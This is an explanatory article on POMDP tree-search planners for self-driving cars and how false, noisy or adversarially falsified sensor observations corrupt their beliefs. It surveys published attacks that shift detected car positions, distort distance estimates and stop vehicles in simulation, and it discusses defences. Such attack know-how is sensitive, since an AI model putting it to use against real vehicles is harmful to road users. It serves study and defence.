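# False and noisy observations in online POMDP planning for autonomous driving

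## How does a self-driving car plan with a POMDP and tree search?

A partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP) mathematically models sequential decisions when the true state of the world is hidden and only noisy observations of it are available. Roboticists apply it to self-driving cars because a car can never observe the full state of the road. Its sensors measure positions with some error, a parked van can hide a pedestrian, and no sensor measures what the driver in the next lane intends to do. A POMDP planner keeps a probability distribution over the possible states, called the belief, and chooses actions by simulating many futures from states drawn from it. A false sensor reading changes the belief and therefore the futures that the planner simulates.

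The planners described here work online, meaning that the car plans one action, carries it out, observes, and plans again, often several times a second. The alternative is to compute beforehand what to do in every possible belief. The survey *Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes in Robotics* (Lauri, Hsu and Pajarinen, 2022) puts the limit of exact methods of that kind at a few dozen states, far fewer than traffic has.

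### The model and the belief

In the survey's notation, a POMDP has these parts:

- a set S of states, for example the positions, speeds and intentions of everyone near the car;
- a set A of actions;
- a set Ω of observations;
- a transition model T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s turns into s′ after action a;
- an observation model O(o | s′, a), the probability of observation o when the new state is s′;
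- a reward R(s, a) for taking action a in state s;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less;
- an initial belief b₀.

After each action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives the new belief in every state s′:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / η

The sum uses the transition model to predict how likely each state is now, given the old belief and the car's last action. The factor in front raises the probability of states in which this observation was likely and lowers that of the others. The constant η is the total probability of the observation under the old belief, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one. The new belief summarises every past action and observation, so the planner doesn't need to store the history.

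In a large state space, this sum takes too much computation to do at every step, so planners approximate the belief with particles, each of which is one sampled state. If 15 of 100 particles have a pedestrian on the road, the estimated probability of a pedestrian there is 15%. A particle filter updates the belief by moving the particles forward through a simulator and keeping or weighting each one by how well it fits the new observation.

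### A crosswalk

A small driving example can take its numbers from a classic problem in the survey, in which an agent faces two doors. Behind one is a treasure with a reward of 10, and behind the other is a tiger with a reward of −100. Listening points to the right door with probability 0.85. In the driving version, a crosswalk replaces the doors and is equally likely to be occupied or clear before any sensor reading. Each reading is correct with probability 0.85. The car can "go", which earns 10 if the crosswalk is clear and −100 if it is occupied, or "brake", which earns 0 either way.

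If p is the probability of "occupied", the average reward for going is 10(1 − p) − 100p = 10 − 110p. This is positive only when p is below 1/11, or about 0.09.

Suppose the first reading is "clear". Bayes' rule gives

p = (0.15 × 0.5) / (0.15 × 0.5 + 0.85 × 0.5) = 0.15

and the car brakes, because going would earn −6.5 on average even though the crosswalk is probably clear. Now suppose a second reading also comes back "clear", with nobody stepping on or off in between and with errors that are independent from one reading to the next. Then p falls to 0.03 and going is worth about 6.7. From an even start, then, one "clear" reading is too little and two are enough. A reading of "occupied" exactly cancels a reading of "clear".

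This version needs no search because the car makes only one choice. Search becomes necessary once the car can wait and look again. If it can take one extra reading without penalty, it can brake now, read again, and go only if that reading is "clear". The average reward of this plan is 8.5(1 − p) − 15p, and going at once is better only when p is below about 0.017, a much stricter limit than 1/11. To compute this, a planner has to consider observations the car has not made yet.

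### One cycle of POMCP

The possible futures form a tree that branches on each action, then on each observation that might follow, then on the next action. The value of an action is its expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best continuation, averaged over those observations. Even with only two actions and two observations at each step, a tree ten steps deep ends in more than a million branches. Monte Carlo tree search avoids building the whole tree by estimating the values from sampled futures and adding branches mostly where the results look good.

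*Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (Silver and Veness, 2010) brought this method to POMDPs with a planner called POMCP, which *Ensuring Logic in the Fog* (2026) describes as widely adopted. One cycle runs as follows.

1. The planner draws a particle at random from the root belief, the belief from which the current search starts. With p at 0.15, about 15 simulations in 100 begin with someone on the crosswalk.
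2. It chooses an action by an upper confidence bound. For each action a after history h (the actions and observations so far), it computes V(ha) + c√(log N(h) / N(ha)) and takes the largest. V is the average return of that action up to now, N counts visits, and c sets how strongly the planner favours actions that it has seldom tried.
3. A simulator takes the state and the action and returns a next state, a reward and an observation. The simulated observation determines which branch the simulation follows next, and steps 2 and 3 repeat down the tree.
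4. When the simulation runs past the edge of the tree, the planner adds one new node there and finishes with a rollout, a run under some simple policy such as random actions.
5. The planner backs up the total discounted reward: every action along the path gets the return that followed it, averaged into its V.
6. When time runs out, the car executes the action with the highest average at the root. Silver and Veness could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second.
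7. The real sensors deliver a real observation. The branch for that action and that observation becomes the new root, and the planner discards the rest of the tree.
8. The particles stored at the new root become the new belief, and the next search starts from them.

The bonus in step 2 matters most early in the search. Suppose the planner has run 100 simulations, 90 braking and 10 going, and one of the 10 hit a pedestrian. Going then averages −1 and braking 0. With c at 100, the bonus is about 68 for going and 23 for braking, so the planner tries going again. As the count for going rises, its bonus shrinks and its average settles near the true value of −6.5.

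Steps 7 and 8 perform the Bayes update without using its formula. In the basic filter that Silver and Veness describe, the planner picks a particle, simulates the action the car really took, and keeps the resulting state only if the simulated observation matches the real one. It repeats this until it has enough particles. Silver and Veness also add artificial noise to some particles, because this kind of filter can lose every particle near the true state (particle deprivation).

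The first five steps don't use the sensors. The simulator generates every observation in the tree, with probabilities set by the observation model, and real observations enter only through the belief update between searches. A false reading therefore affects the search only by changing the mix of start states in step 1. Silver and Veness prove that the value estimates converge to the optimal values as the number of simulations N grows, with an error that shrinks in proportion to log N / N, provided the root belief is correct. More computing time brings the planner closer to the best action for its current belief, even if that belief is wrong.

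### DESPOT and continuous observations

DESPOT (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016), the other planner used in much of the driving work, fixes K scenarios before the search begins, whereas POMCP draws new random outcomes in every simulation. Each scenario consists of a start state drawn from the belief and a list of random numbers that determines the outcome of every later chance event, so a given sequence of actions can produce only one trajectory in that scenario. The tree still contains every action, but only those observations that occur in some scenario. For a tree of depth D, this reduces the number of nodes from the order of |A|ᴰ|Ω|ᴰ to the order of |A|ᴰK. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, 500 scenarios were enough for some very large problems.

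With a small sample, the planner can overfit by finding a plan that suits these 500 futures and few others. DESPOT counters this by penalizing plans according to their size. Ye and colleagues also criticize POMCP's search as too greedy, because its confidence bound can keep it in a promising branch for a very long time, and its worst-case running time is extremely poor. They ran DESPOT in real time on a driverless golf cart among pedestrians. A false reading affects both planners in the same way, because DESPOT also draws its start states from the root belief and its observations from the model.

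Both work poorly when observations are continuous, such as a measured distance or speed. Two simulations almost never produce the same real number, so each simulated observation opens a new branch and the tree becomes wide and shallow. Progressive widening is a partial remedy that limits the number of branches and sends later simulations down existing ones. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2018), in *Online Algorithms for POMDPs with Continuous State, Action, and Observation Spaces*, showed that this is not enough because each branch still holds only the one state that generated its observation, so no uncertainty remains one step into the tree. They proved that the values from a slightly modified version of POMCP with widening converge to those of QMDP, an approximation that assumes all uncertainty disappears after the first action.

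In the crosswalk example, QMDP overestimates the value of waiting. At p = 0.15 and without discounting, waiting for one more reading is worth about 5.0, but QMDP values it at 8.5 because it assumes the true state will be revealed at the next step. This assumption also gives the planner no reason to take an action just to gain information, such as edging forward for a better view.

Sunberg and Kochenderfer address this by weighting the particles. Their planner POMCPOW adds each new simulated state to the branch it follows, weighted by the probability of that branch's observation in that state. Their second planner, PFT-DPW, runs a small particle filter with a fixed number of particles at each node. They compared the planners on a toy problem in which the agent must act at position 0 on a line but can measure its position well only near position 10. POMCPOW scored 56 and PFT-DPW 57, while DESPOT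 and POMCP with widening headed straight for the target and scored about −7. Dividing the observations into coarse bins let the older planners do well on this one-dimensional problem (POMCP reached 61). It didn't help in a submarine hunt with more observation dimensions, where both scored about 28, compared with 69 for POMCPOW and 77 for PFT-DPW. DESPOT scored highest on a fully discrete problem.

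To compute its weights, POMCPOW needs an explicit formula for the probability of any observation in any state, whereas POMCP needs only a simulator that can produce observations. Someone using POMCPOW therefore has to specify how wrong the sensors can be.

### Planners that drive

Hi-Drive, also called *BoT-Drive* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), is a working planner with all of these parts, and its search is built on DESPOT. A state contains the position, speed, acceleration and heading of each road user. For each road user other than the self-driving car, it also contains a hidden intention (follow the lane, change left or change right) and a hidden driving style, such as the driver's preferred speed. The observations are the physical states with Gaussian noise, in which small errors are common and large ones very rare.

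The belief update has two levels. For each possible intention m, a particle filter tracks physical states and driving styles as if m were true. A second filter then compares the intentions by how well each one predicted the latest observation:

bₜ(m) = η p(oₜ | m) bₜ₋₁(m)

Here η is again the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. If another car drifts towards the left lane marking, the probability of "change left" rises because that manoeuvre predicted the drift better than "follow the lane" did. The self-driving car chooses from the same three manoeuvres. Its rewards are mostly penalties: for collisions, with a penalty that grows with speed, for departing from the desired speed, for straying from the goal lane, and a constant charge for each lane change. The search looks up to 9 seconds ahead and restarts about ten times a second.

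Planning from a whole belief reduced collisions in tests of Hi-Drive. On 100 traffic scenes recorded in Shanghai, each 40 seconds long, Hi-Drive had no collisions, while a version that planned from the single most likely scenario had a collision rate of 2%. On nuPlan, a benchmark of recorded city driving, Hi-Drive collided in 0.81% of 1,118 regular scenes, against 2.15% for PDM, the winner of the benchmark's 2023 competition. On 272 hard scenes the collision rates were close, at 4.41% for Hi-Drive and 4.78% for PDM, but Hi-Drive's overall score was still clearly higher.

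Hi-Drive uses a hand-written belief update, whereas *Learning Online Belief Prediction for Efficient POMDP Planning in Autonomous Driving* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2024) trains a neural network to update the belief. The observations are a map and the recent tracks of the 16 nearest road users. For up to eight of these road users, the network combines its previous internal state, the new observation and the car's own planned motion to predict six possible trajectories each over the next 8 seconds, with a probability for each trajectory. These trajectories and their probabilities form the belief. A Monte Carlo tree search then tests sequences of four two-second manoeuvres against the predicted trajectories, penalising collision risk, discomfort, leaving the route and driving at the wrong speed.

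The search simulates no observations and does not update these predictions as it goes deeper. It uses the trajectories computed at the root in place of anything the car might learn later. Huang and colleagues tested the planner in a simulator on 200 scenarios replayed from recorded traffic, and it succeeded in 98% of them. With a network that kept no memory between moments, the planner succeeded in 94%, and the network's predictions changed far more from one moment to the next.

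When this planner adds up collision risk, it ignores every predicted trajectory with a probability below 0.15. A car that applied the same cut-off at the crosswalk would ignore a 10% chance of a pedestrian, even though going already has a negative expected value at 10%. In Huang and colleagues' tests, including all trajectories left the success rate unchanged and slightly lowered the driving-quality score, but 200 scenarios are few for judging rare collisions.

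The latest planner in this line, *Vec-QMDP* (Jin, Dong and colleagues, 2026), scales up Hi-Drive by using the QMDP approximation, which gives up simulated observations for speed. It samples scenarios from the root belief, solves each one separately as if everything in it were known, and averages the results for each first action. Because the scenarios do not depend on one another, a processor can solve them in parallel. The planner builds its trees 227 to 1,073 times as fast as a serial POMDP planner and can search more than 10,000 futures within milliseconds, though they all start from the same root belief.

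The penalties in such planners can be far more lopsided than those in the crosswalk example. *Closing the Planning-Learning Loop with Application to Autonomous Driving* (Cai and Hsu, 2021) sets the penalty for a collision at speed v to 1000 × (v² + 0.5), which comes to 36,500 at the car's top speed of 6 metres per second. An earlier version of the model, in *LeTS-Drive* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2019), uses the same formula and a penalty of 0.1 for each time step spent on the road. With such a large collision penalty, even a small probability of a pedestrian in the path should make the car slow down, provided that the belief includes the pedestrian.

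Their observation models allow for less uncertainty. Cai, Luo and colleagues assume that the car observes positions and velocities exactly, and that only the pedestrians' destinations are hidden. *HyPlan* (2025) allows for pedestrians who are out of sight but assumes no sensing noise for those in view. Cai and Hsu acknowledge that sensors detect physical states imperfectly, but the observation in their model is the true physical state rounded to discrete values. Hi-Drive goes further than these by including Gaussian noise, which covers errors such as detecting a pedestrian half a metre from her true position, but not missed pedestrians or detections of pedestrians who don't exist.

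## Who can falsify what the planner observes, and in what ways?

A POMDP planner's observation model includes the probability of sensor errors. At the crosswalk, the model assumes that 15% of readings are wrong, so the chance of two false "clear" readings in a row is about 2%. The belief update accounts for such errors as long as they occur as often as the model assumes and independently of one another.

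A fault such as dirt on the lens can make a sensor report "clear" every time. Two false readings in a row at an occupied crosswalk are then certain, but the planner still uses an error probability of 2%. An attacker can also choose when the errors happen, so a sensor may appear reliable for hours and fail only when a pedestrian steps onto the road.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (Schott, Delas and colleagues, 2024), a survey of attacks on learned policies, groups together deliberate attacks, sensor failures and differences between simulated and real sensors. All three change what the agent perceives but not the state of the world, so they do harm only by changing what the agent does. A planner that keeps a belief carries a false reading forward, so the changed action may come several steps after the reading.

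*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (2023) distinguishes observation attacks from attacks on the state, action or reward. Pushing a shopping trolley into the road changes the state, and the car should brake. An observation attack would instead make the planner perceive a trolley when the road is empty.

### What the planner receives

False observations reach the planner in four main forms:

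- A hidden object. The planner receives an empty road where a pedestrian is standing, as with a false "clear" at the crosswalk.
- A phantom object. The planner receives a pedestrian or a car that does not exist.
- A shifted position or speed. The object exists, but the planner receives the wrong place or motion for it. A small error in position can imply a large error in speed: if a car appears to jump half a metre sideways between two frames a tenth of a second apart, its sideways speed appears to be 5 metres per second, unless the tracking software smooths the jump.
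- A delayed or replayed reading. The planner receives an observation of an earlier moment as if it were current. With a delay of half a second, a car travelling at 10 metres per second appears 5 metres behind its real position.

Different forms of falsification can have the same effect. For example, shifting a stopped car's observed position out of the lane hides the obstacle from the planner, as removing the car from the observations would.

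Attackers can also block a signal. *Qualitative Planning in Imperfect Information Games with Active Sensing* (Kulkarni, Han and colleagues, 2021) mentions this possibility alongside delayed signals and injected false data. When a sensor is blocked, the planner can detect that the reading is missing, whereas with a hidden object it receives a reading that shows an empty road.

### What the attacker knows and can change

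Schott and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker knows the agent's architecture, parameters and training data, and black-box if the attacker must work from the agent's visible behaviour. Many of the white-box attacks in their survey use the gradient of a neural network, which shows how each small change to the input would change the output. POMCP's search has no such gradient, because it counts visits and compares averages. But the perception network that supplies its observations has one, and studies of attacks on driving often assume that the attacker knows only this network.

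Most studies also limit the size of each alteration, since the problem is trivial if an attacker can replace every observation with anything. Attackers also differ in how many alterations they can make and when. Some must fix a pattern in advance and leave it in place, while others can respond to traffic from frame to frame. Schott and colleagues distinguish short-term aims, such as changing the next action as much as possible, from long-term ones, such as lowering the total reward or causing a crash.

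An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed has less freedom still. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* (Zhang, Zhang and Mao, 2026) sets a fixed limit of half a metre per frame, chosen to stay below the thresholds of existing detectors. *Illusory Attacks* (2022) formally limits detectability itself, using an information-theoretic measure. A limit on distance alone can miss suspicious patterns over time. For example, a car that appears to jump half a metre left and then half a metre right in alternate frames stays within the limit, but its motion is implausible.

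### Formal models of a false observation

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) defines the state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP). The agent would see the true state s without interference, but an adversary shows it another state ν(s) instead. The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), while the next state still depends on s and that action. The adversary must choose ν(s) from a set B(s) of allowed states, which could contain, for example, every position within half a metre of the true one.

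For a fixed policy π, the agent's value against the worst adversary satisfies

V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′ | s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)]

The false state ŝ appears only in the policy. The transition probabilities p and the reward R depend on the true state, because a false reading does not change where a pedestrian actually is.

The formal analysis assumes that the alteration follows a fixed rule and depends only on the current state. The policies that Zhang, Chen and colleagues consider also react only to the current observation. Under these conditions there may be no policy that is best in every state, and random behaviour can beat every deterministic policy. In their three-state example, the adversary shows the agent the wrong state each time and reduces the best ordinary policy to zero reward. An agent that acts at random still earns some reward, because it ignores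 its observations and the adversary can't hurt it.

An SA-MDP contains no belief, so it leaves out the earlier observations that a POMDP planner could use to doubt a false one. A POMDP can include the attacker by changing the observation function, as Schott and colleagues do. In simplified notation, if ξ(o′ | s, o) is the probability that the attacker turns the real observation o into o′ when the state is s, the altered function is

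O′(o′ | s) = Σₒ O(o | s) ξ(o′ | s, o)

An attacker could turn half of all "occupied" readings at the crosswalk into "clear" and leave the "clear" readings alone. With someone on the crosswalk, the probability of receiving "clear" would then rise from 0.15 to 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.5 = 0.575. A planner that doesn't account for the attack would still use 0.15. The attack doesn't change the states, the rewards or the effects of the car's actions. The survey's general model lets the attacker see the true state, the observation and the agent's action, but it also allows for attackers who know less. *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP* (2020) applies falsified observations to POMCP.

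According to *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024), the defender's problem reduces to a POMDP if the attacker follows a fixed policy, even a randomized one. O′ is then an ordinary observation function, because ξ is fixed. Zhang, Chen and colleagues write that a POMDP's observation probabilities cannot capture the worst case. Both statements can be true, because an attacker can also adapt ξ to the agent's policy, as *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) points out. A planner that had learned the correct O′ could therefore be wrong again as soon as the attacker responded to its new behaviour.

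Kulkarni and colleagues study a much weaker attacker, who can block sensors but can't falsify their readings. Each sensor in their game covers a set of states and reports whether the true state is among them. At every step, the robot chooses an action and a group of sensors to query. The attacker, who sees the true state, chooses which sensors to jam, and a jammed sensor returns "?". The robot's objective is to reach a goal state with probability one, and it mistakes the jamming for random failures of the wireless network.

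In one example, the robot's action can lead to states s₀, s₁ or s₂. Sensor 0 covers s₀ and s₁, and sensor 1 covers s₁ and s₂, so the two readings together always identify the state. If the attacker jams sensor 0 and sensor 1 reads "yes", the robot can't tell s₁ from s₂, and the action it should take in s₁ is unsafe in s₂.

Every answer the robot receives is truthful, so it never rules out the true state. The attacker can only stop it from ruling out other states. This restriction makes the game and its strategies easier to analyse, but it excludes phantom objects, shifted positions and false reports of an empty road.

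### An attack through shared perception

Recent driving studies show that attackers can produce such false inputs, at least in simulation and on recorded data. None of the three studies described here tested a POMDP planner.

Connected cars can share sensor data to see past obstacles, a technique called collaborative perception. In the systems that Zhang, Zhang and Mao attacked, each car uses a neural network to extract a map of features from its lidar (laser scanner) data and sends that map to other cars. The receiving car merges these maps before it detects objects. The attacker controls one of the participating cars and sends messages with a valid identity, so checking the sender does not stop the attack. The attacker knows the perception network but not the victim's tracking, prediction or planning software.

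The attack makes a real car appear in a slightly different place. Zhang, Zhang and Mao tested it on single frames, aiming to shift the car's apparent position by 0.5 to 2 metres. They counted a success when the area shared by the detected box and the intended false box was more than half of their combined area. The success rate was 75% to 94% on simulated data, depending on the network, and 76% on data from real vehicles.

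Applying shifts of at most half a metre over three consecutive frames produced a tracking error of about 1.4 metres. The prediction software extended the false movement, so its forecast for the next two seconds was typically off by 3 to 5 metres. To the victim, a car staying in its lane could seem to be cutting in.

The abstract reports unsafe behaviour, such as unnecessary hard braking, in up to 50% of scenarios. This figure comes from recorded traffic, in which the victim cannot react. It counts cases in which the predicted gap between the two cars fell below 3 metres. Zhang, Zhang and Mao say driving software would make an emergency stop at that distance. The rate ranged from 19% to 50% on simulated recordings, depending on the network and the attacker's level of knowledge, but was only 7% to 11% on recordings from real vehicles.

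A smaller test in the driving simulator CARLA measured actual braking. The victim used adaptive cruise control, which keeps a safe distance from the car ahead. When the attack made a neighbouring car appear to be in the victim's lane, the victim braked on a clear road in 9 of 12 runs and lost 52% of its speed within a second on average. When the attack made a stopped car appear to be outside the lane, the victim braked late in 4 of 10 runs. In those four, the time left before a collision fell from 2.6 seconds to less than 1.5. These runs show that small shifts in a car's apparent position can affect braking, but 22 runs can't establish how often this would happen on real roads.

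Zhang, Zhang and Mao also propose a detector, PoseGuard. For each object that could affect the car's planned path, it checks whether the shared detection disagrees with the car's own sensor data, then compares the data that different cars sent about that object. Existing detectors, most of which look for disagreement over the whole scene, caught no more than about 13% of the multi-frame attacks. PoseGuard caught 58% to 84% on simulated data, which the abstract summarises as 80%, and 49% to 53% on real-world data. It also detected the attack in all 22 CARLA runs.

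The recorded-data results allow for false alarms in 5% of clean cases. An object checked ten times a second would then trigger a false alarm about every two seconds. PoseGuard also relies on the attacker amplifying its false data to outweigh the data from honest cars. Without amplification, PoseGuard caught only 9% to 15% of the single-frame attacks, although fewer of those attacks succeeded (42% to 68% on simulated data). Zhang, Zhang and Mao don't claim to have solved the problem, and they leave open what the car should do once it has found a suspicious object.

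### From a fooled model to a driving error

*Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested the neural network that OpenPilot, Comma.ai's commercial driver-assistance system, uses to interpret images from the car's own camera. It altered the part of recorded video frames showing the vehicle ahead, and compared the network's distance estimates with those for the clean frames. When that vehicle was within 20 metres, random Gaussian noise changed the estimate by 0.30 metres on average. The strongest optimised alteration made the vehicle appear 34.45 metres farther away. A system that passes a test with random noise can therefore still be very vulnerable to an attacker.

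Random noise was sometimes the more serious problem. Chen and colleagues also tested a separate network, YOLOv8, on stop signs. It found only 63% of the signs under Gaussian noise, compared with 89% under the alteration that had caused the largest distance errors.

None of the defences Chen and colleagues tried worked against every kind of image alteration. Retraining the OpenPilot network on a mixture of altered images reduced the worst close-range error from 34.45 to 5.84 metres. But in frames with random noise, the retrained network estimated that vehicles 60 to 80 metres away were about 43 metres closer than they were. Another method, which used a generative model to repair each image, took one to two seconds per image, far too slow for a moving car. Chen and colleagues used only recorded images, so they didn't test whether the car would have braked late or crashed.

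In *Attacking Autonomous Driving Agents with Adversarial Machine Learning*, Wong, Li and colleagues (2025) attacked three complete driving agents, TCP, NEAT and Rails, in the CARLA simulator. The agents came from a public competition, the CARLA Leaderboard. The attacker knows the parameters of the agent's camera network and can place a printed pattern in the scene, but cannot change the pattern afterwards or interfere with GPS. Patterns designed to stop the car worked on all three agents. In the test with TCP, a patch of random noise did not stop the car.

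Patterns designed to steer the car were much less effective. They fooled the networks of TCP and NEAT into predicting the wrong direction, but the cars kept to their lanes. Both agents have a rule that uses the direction of the next GPS waypoint when the network's predicted path departs too far from that direction. When Wong and colleagues switched this rule off in TCP, the attack pushed the car out of its lane. NEAT still followed the turn with its rule switched off, probably because of the controller that converts its planned path into steering commands. Wong and colleagues calculate that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations in the simulated town.

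The steering rule protects the car because it uses a signal that this attacker cannot alter. Wong and colleagues did not test an attacker who can also falsify the GPS position, who might get past the rule. They used only two locations in one town and turned off realistic lighting on the patterns, so success rates on real streets could be quite different.

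## How does a false observation change the root belief?

The belief update applies Bayes' rule to every reading, true or false. The effect is easiest to follow in odds. If p is the probability that the crosswalk is occupied, the odds are p / (1 − p), so a probability of 0.5 means odds of 1 and a probability of 0.8 means odds of 4. As long as nobody steps on or off between readings, Bayes' rule becomes a single multiplication:

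new odds = old odds × O(o | occupied) / O(o | clear)

The fraction is the likelihood ratio of the reading o. If the sensor is right 85% of the time, a reading of "occupied" multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67, and a reading of "clear" divides them by the same number.

Suppose someone is on the crosswalk and a sensor with 85% accuracy is about to report it correctly. If an attacker flips the reading to "clear", the planner divides the odds that someone is there by 0.85/0.15 = 5.67 instead of multiplying them by it. The odds end up 5.67² = 32.1 times lower than they would have been. For a sensor of accuracy q, the factor is (q/(1 − q))², whatever the planner believed beforehand.

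Zhang and Zhu, in *Deceptive Kernel Function on Observations of Discrete POMDP*, arrive at the same number, 32.11, as an upper bound on a different ratio: the probability of the true state after a true reading divided by its probability after a false one. At an accuracy of 0.85, this ratio is close to 32.11 only when the prior probability of the true state is near zero, and it falls toward 1 as the prior rises. From a prior of 0.01, a true reading leads to 0.054 and a false one to 0.0018, a ratio of about 30. From 0.5 the results are 0.85 and 0.15, a ratio of 5.7, and from 0.9 they are 0.98 and 0.61, a ratio of 1.6. The difference between the two results is largest at a prior of 0.5, where it is 0.70.

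### The crosswalk with someone on it

Suppose the crosswalk is occupied and the planner initially assigns "occupied" a probability of 0.5. A false "clear" reading changes the belief exactly as a correct one does, so the probability of "occupied" again falls to 0.15 after one false reading and to 0.030 after two. Two correct "occupied" readings would have raised it to 0.970.

While the state stays the same, the belief depends only on how many more readings there are of one kind than the other, not on their order. After two false readings, the planner therefore needs two correct ones to return to 0.5, and four to reach the 0.970 that two would have given it without the attack. It needs two correct readings to make up for each false one, because one cancels the false reading and the other replaces the correct reading it displaced.

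If the car must choose right after a reading, the attacker therefore needs two false readings to bring the belief p from 0.5 to below 1/11, the limit below which the car goes. If p starts between about 0.017 and 0.36, one flipped reading is enough to put it on the wrong side of the limit.

### Why a trusted sensor gives an attacker more leverage

The likelihood ratio comes from the planner's observation model, so how far a false observation shifts the belief depends on how accurate the planner assumes the sensor to be. In the table, the crosswalk is occupied, and the initial belief gives equal probability to occupied and empty.

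| Assumed accuracy | Factor by which one flipped reading lowers the odds | p after one false "clear" | p after two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.25 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| 0.85 | 32.1 | 0.15 | 0.030 |
| 0.95 | 361 | 0.05 | 0.0028 |
| 0.99 | 9,801 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

If the assumed accuracy exceeds 10/11, or about 0.91, one false "clear" lowers a belief of 0.5 below the limit for going. Higher assumed accuracy gives correct readings the same added weight, so they also correct the belief faster. It still helps an attacker who can time the false reading, because altering one reading just before the car decides leaves no time for that correction.

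If the model assumes perfect readings, one false "clear" sets p, the probability that the crosswalk is occupied, to zero. If the model also assumes that the crosswalk's state cannot change, a later "occupied" reading has zero probability under the belief. The update formula then divides by zero, and the planner needs an extra rule to continue.

### What particles add

POMCP's filter keeps a particle only if its simulated observation matches the real one. If 500 of 1,000 particles have someone on the crosswalk and the sensor falsely reports "clear", about 15% of those "occupied" particles simulate "clear" by chance, so the filter keeps about 75 of them. It also keeps about 85% of the 500 "clear" particles, or about 425. The share of "occupied" particles falls from 0.5 to 75 in 500, or 0.15, which matches Bayes' rule.

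When false readings have made the true state unlikely, a small particle set may contain no particles that represent it. After two false readings, the exact belief in "occupied" is 0.030. If the filter draws 30 particles independently at that probability, the chance that none of them has a pedestrian is 0.97³⁰, or about 40%. With 100 particles, it is about 5%. A filter that starts from an even belief and redraws 30 particles after each of the two readings does slightly worse, at about 43%, because an unlucky first draw carries over into the second. Larger sets have the same problem after more false readings. After five, the exact belief is 0.00017, and even a set of 1,000 has no "occupied" particle about 84% of the time.

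This loss is called particle deprivation, and correct readings cannot undo it because the filter can only draw from states already in its particle set. Suppose all the particles are "clear" and the sensor now correctly reports "occupied". The filter simulates a reading for each particle it draws, and about 15% of the time a "clear" particle produces "occupied" as a sensor error. The filter keeps those particles and continues drawing until the set is full, so every particle in the new set is also "clear". Four correct readings would raise the exact belief in "occupied" from 0.030 to 0.970, but the particle estimate stays at zero no matter how many readings follow.

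POMCP can also run short of particles because it takes them from the states that the last search left at the new root. *Factored Online Planning in Many-Agent POMDPs* (2023) points out that the number of these particles depends on how often the simulations reached the new root's history. Few simulations will have produced a phantom pedestrian. If its probability under the belief is 1 in 10,000, the filter needs on average 10,000 attempts for each particle it accepts. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) notes that the new root may contain no state that explains the real observation.

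Weighted filters, such as the one in POMCPOW, lower the weight of particles that fit the observation badly instead of discarding them. These filters usually fail through weight collapse, in which a few particles hold most of the weight. *Conditional Deep Generative Models for Belief State Planning* (2025) calls this particle depletion. High-dimensional states and long sequences of actions and observations make it worse. To counter it, many filters resample by drawing a new set of particles in proportion to the weights and then making all the weights equal.

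A weighted filter can lose the true state when it resamples. Until then, an "occupied" particle with a tiny weight is still in the set, and correct readings can raise its weight again. Filters often resample when the effective sample size, 1 / Σw², where the w are the normalised weights, drops below half the number of particles. With 100 particles, half of them "occupied", the effective size is about 67 after one false "clear", 53 after two and 51 after three. It never falls below 50, so the filter doesn't resample and can still recover the pedestrian. In traffic, however, the same particles also describe other road users. A precise reading of another car's position can trigger resampling, and the low-weight particles with a pedestrian are then likely to disappear.

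The same measure shows how evenly the weight is spread, so it cannot detect a wrong belief. If every particle has the state "clear" with equal weight, the set gets the highest possible score, even when that state is wrong.

### Where fresh particles come from

Since the filter can't recover a missing state by itself, planners add new particles, a step called reinvigoration. After each real observation in their two larger test problems, Silver and Veness added one new particle for every 16 simulations. They made each one by altering an existing particle in a way suited to the problem. In their version of Pac-Man, for example, they moved one or two ghosts to random places and kept the new particle if it was consistent with the last observation.

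That last condition causes trouble when the most recent observation is false. At the crosswalk, new particles that include a pedestrian conflict with a false "clear", so a strict check would reject them. A check that allows for the sensor's error rate would accept some of them.

Another common method draws the new particles from the previous belief and moves them forward using the action the car took. *POMP++* (2021), which uses POMCP to steer a robot searching unknown rooms for an object, reports that this method favours states already in the set. *Unsupervised Active Visual Search with Monte Carlo planning under Uncertain Detections* (Taioli, Giuliari and colleagues, 2023) describes a feedback loop in a similar robot with a known floor map. Object locations that survive one update are more likely to supply the next particles, and a location that drops out may never return, even though the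 object could be there.

Taioli and colleagues replaced this update with one that draws particles evenly from all the locations the robot has not yet seen. They tested it on photographs of eight real apartments, first with perfect object detection and about a thousand simulations per search. The share of successful searches rose from 67% to 79% on average and from 48% to 70% in the three hardest apartments, but hardly changed in the two easiest. Since the detector made no errors, this gain shows how much losing states through sampling alone had lowered the success rate. With a real detector, the same change raised success only from 40% to 44%. The original planner stopped at the first detection, so a false one could end the search in the wrong place however good the particles were. The new update can also fail when the detector misses the object, because it then removes the object's true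 location from the places still to search.

### How long the damage lasts

The example so far assumes that nobody steps on or off the crosswalk, so Bayes' rule gives old readings the same weight as new ones, and it takes ten correct readings to cancel ten false ones. A planner for real traffic also has a transition model, which it uses to spread the belief out again before each new reading.

Suppose the model gives a 5% chance at each step that an occupied crosswalk becomes clear, or a clear one occupied. The prediction then changes p to 0.05 + 0.9p, which moves it a tenth of the way back towards 0.5. Under repeated false "clear" readings, p now settles near 0.011 instead of sinking towards zero. Three correct readings then raise it to 0.27, 0.70 and 0.92, and this recovery takes no longer after a hundred false readings than after ten.

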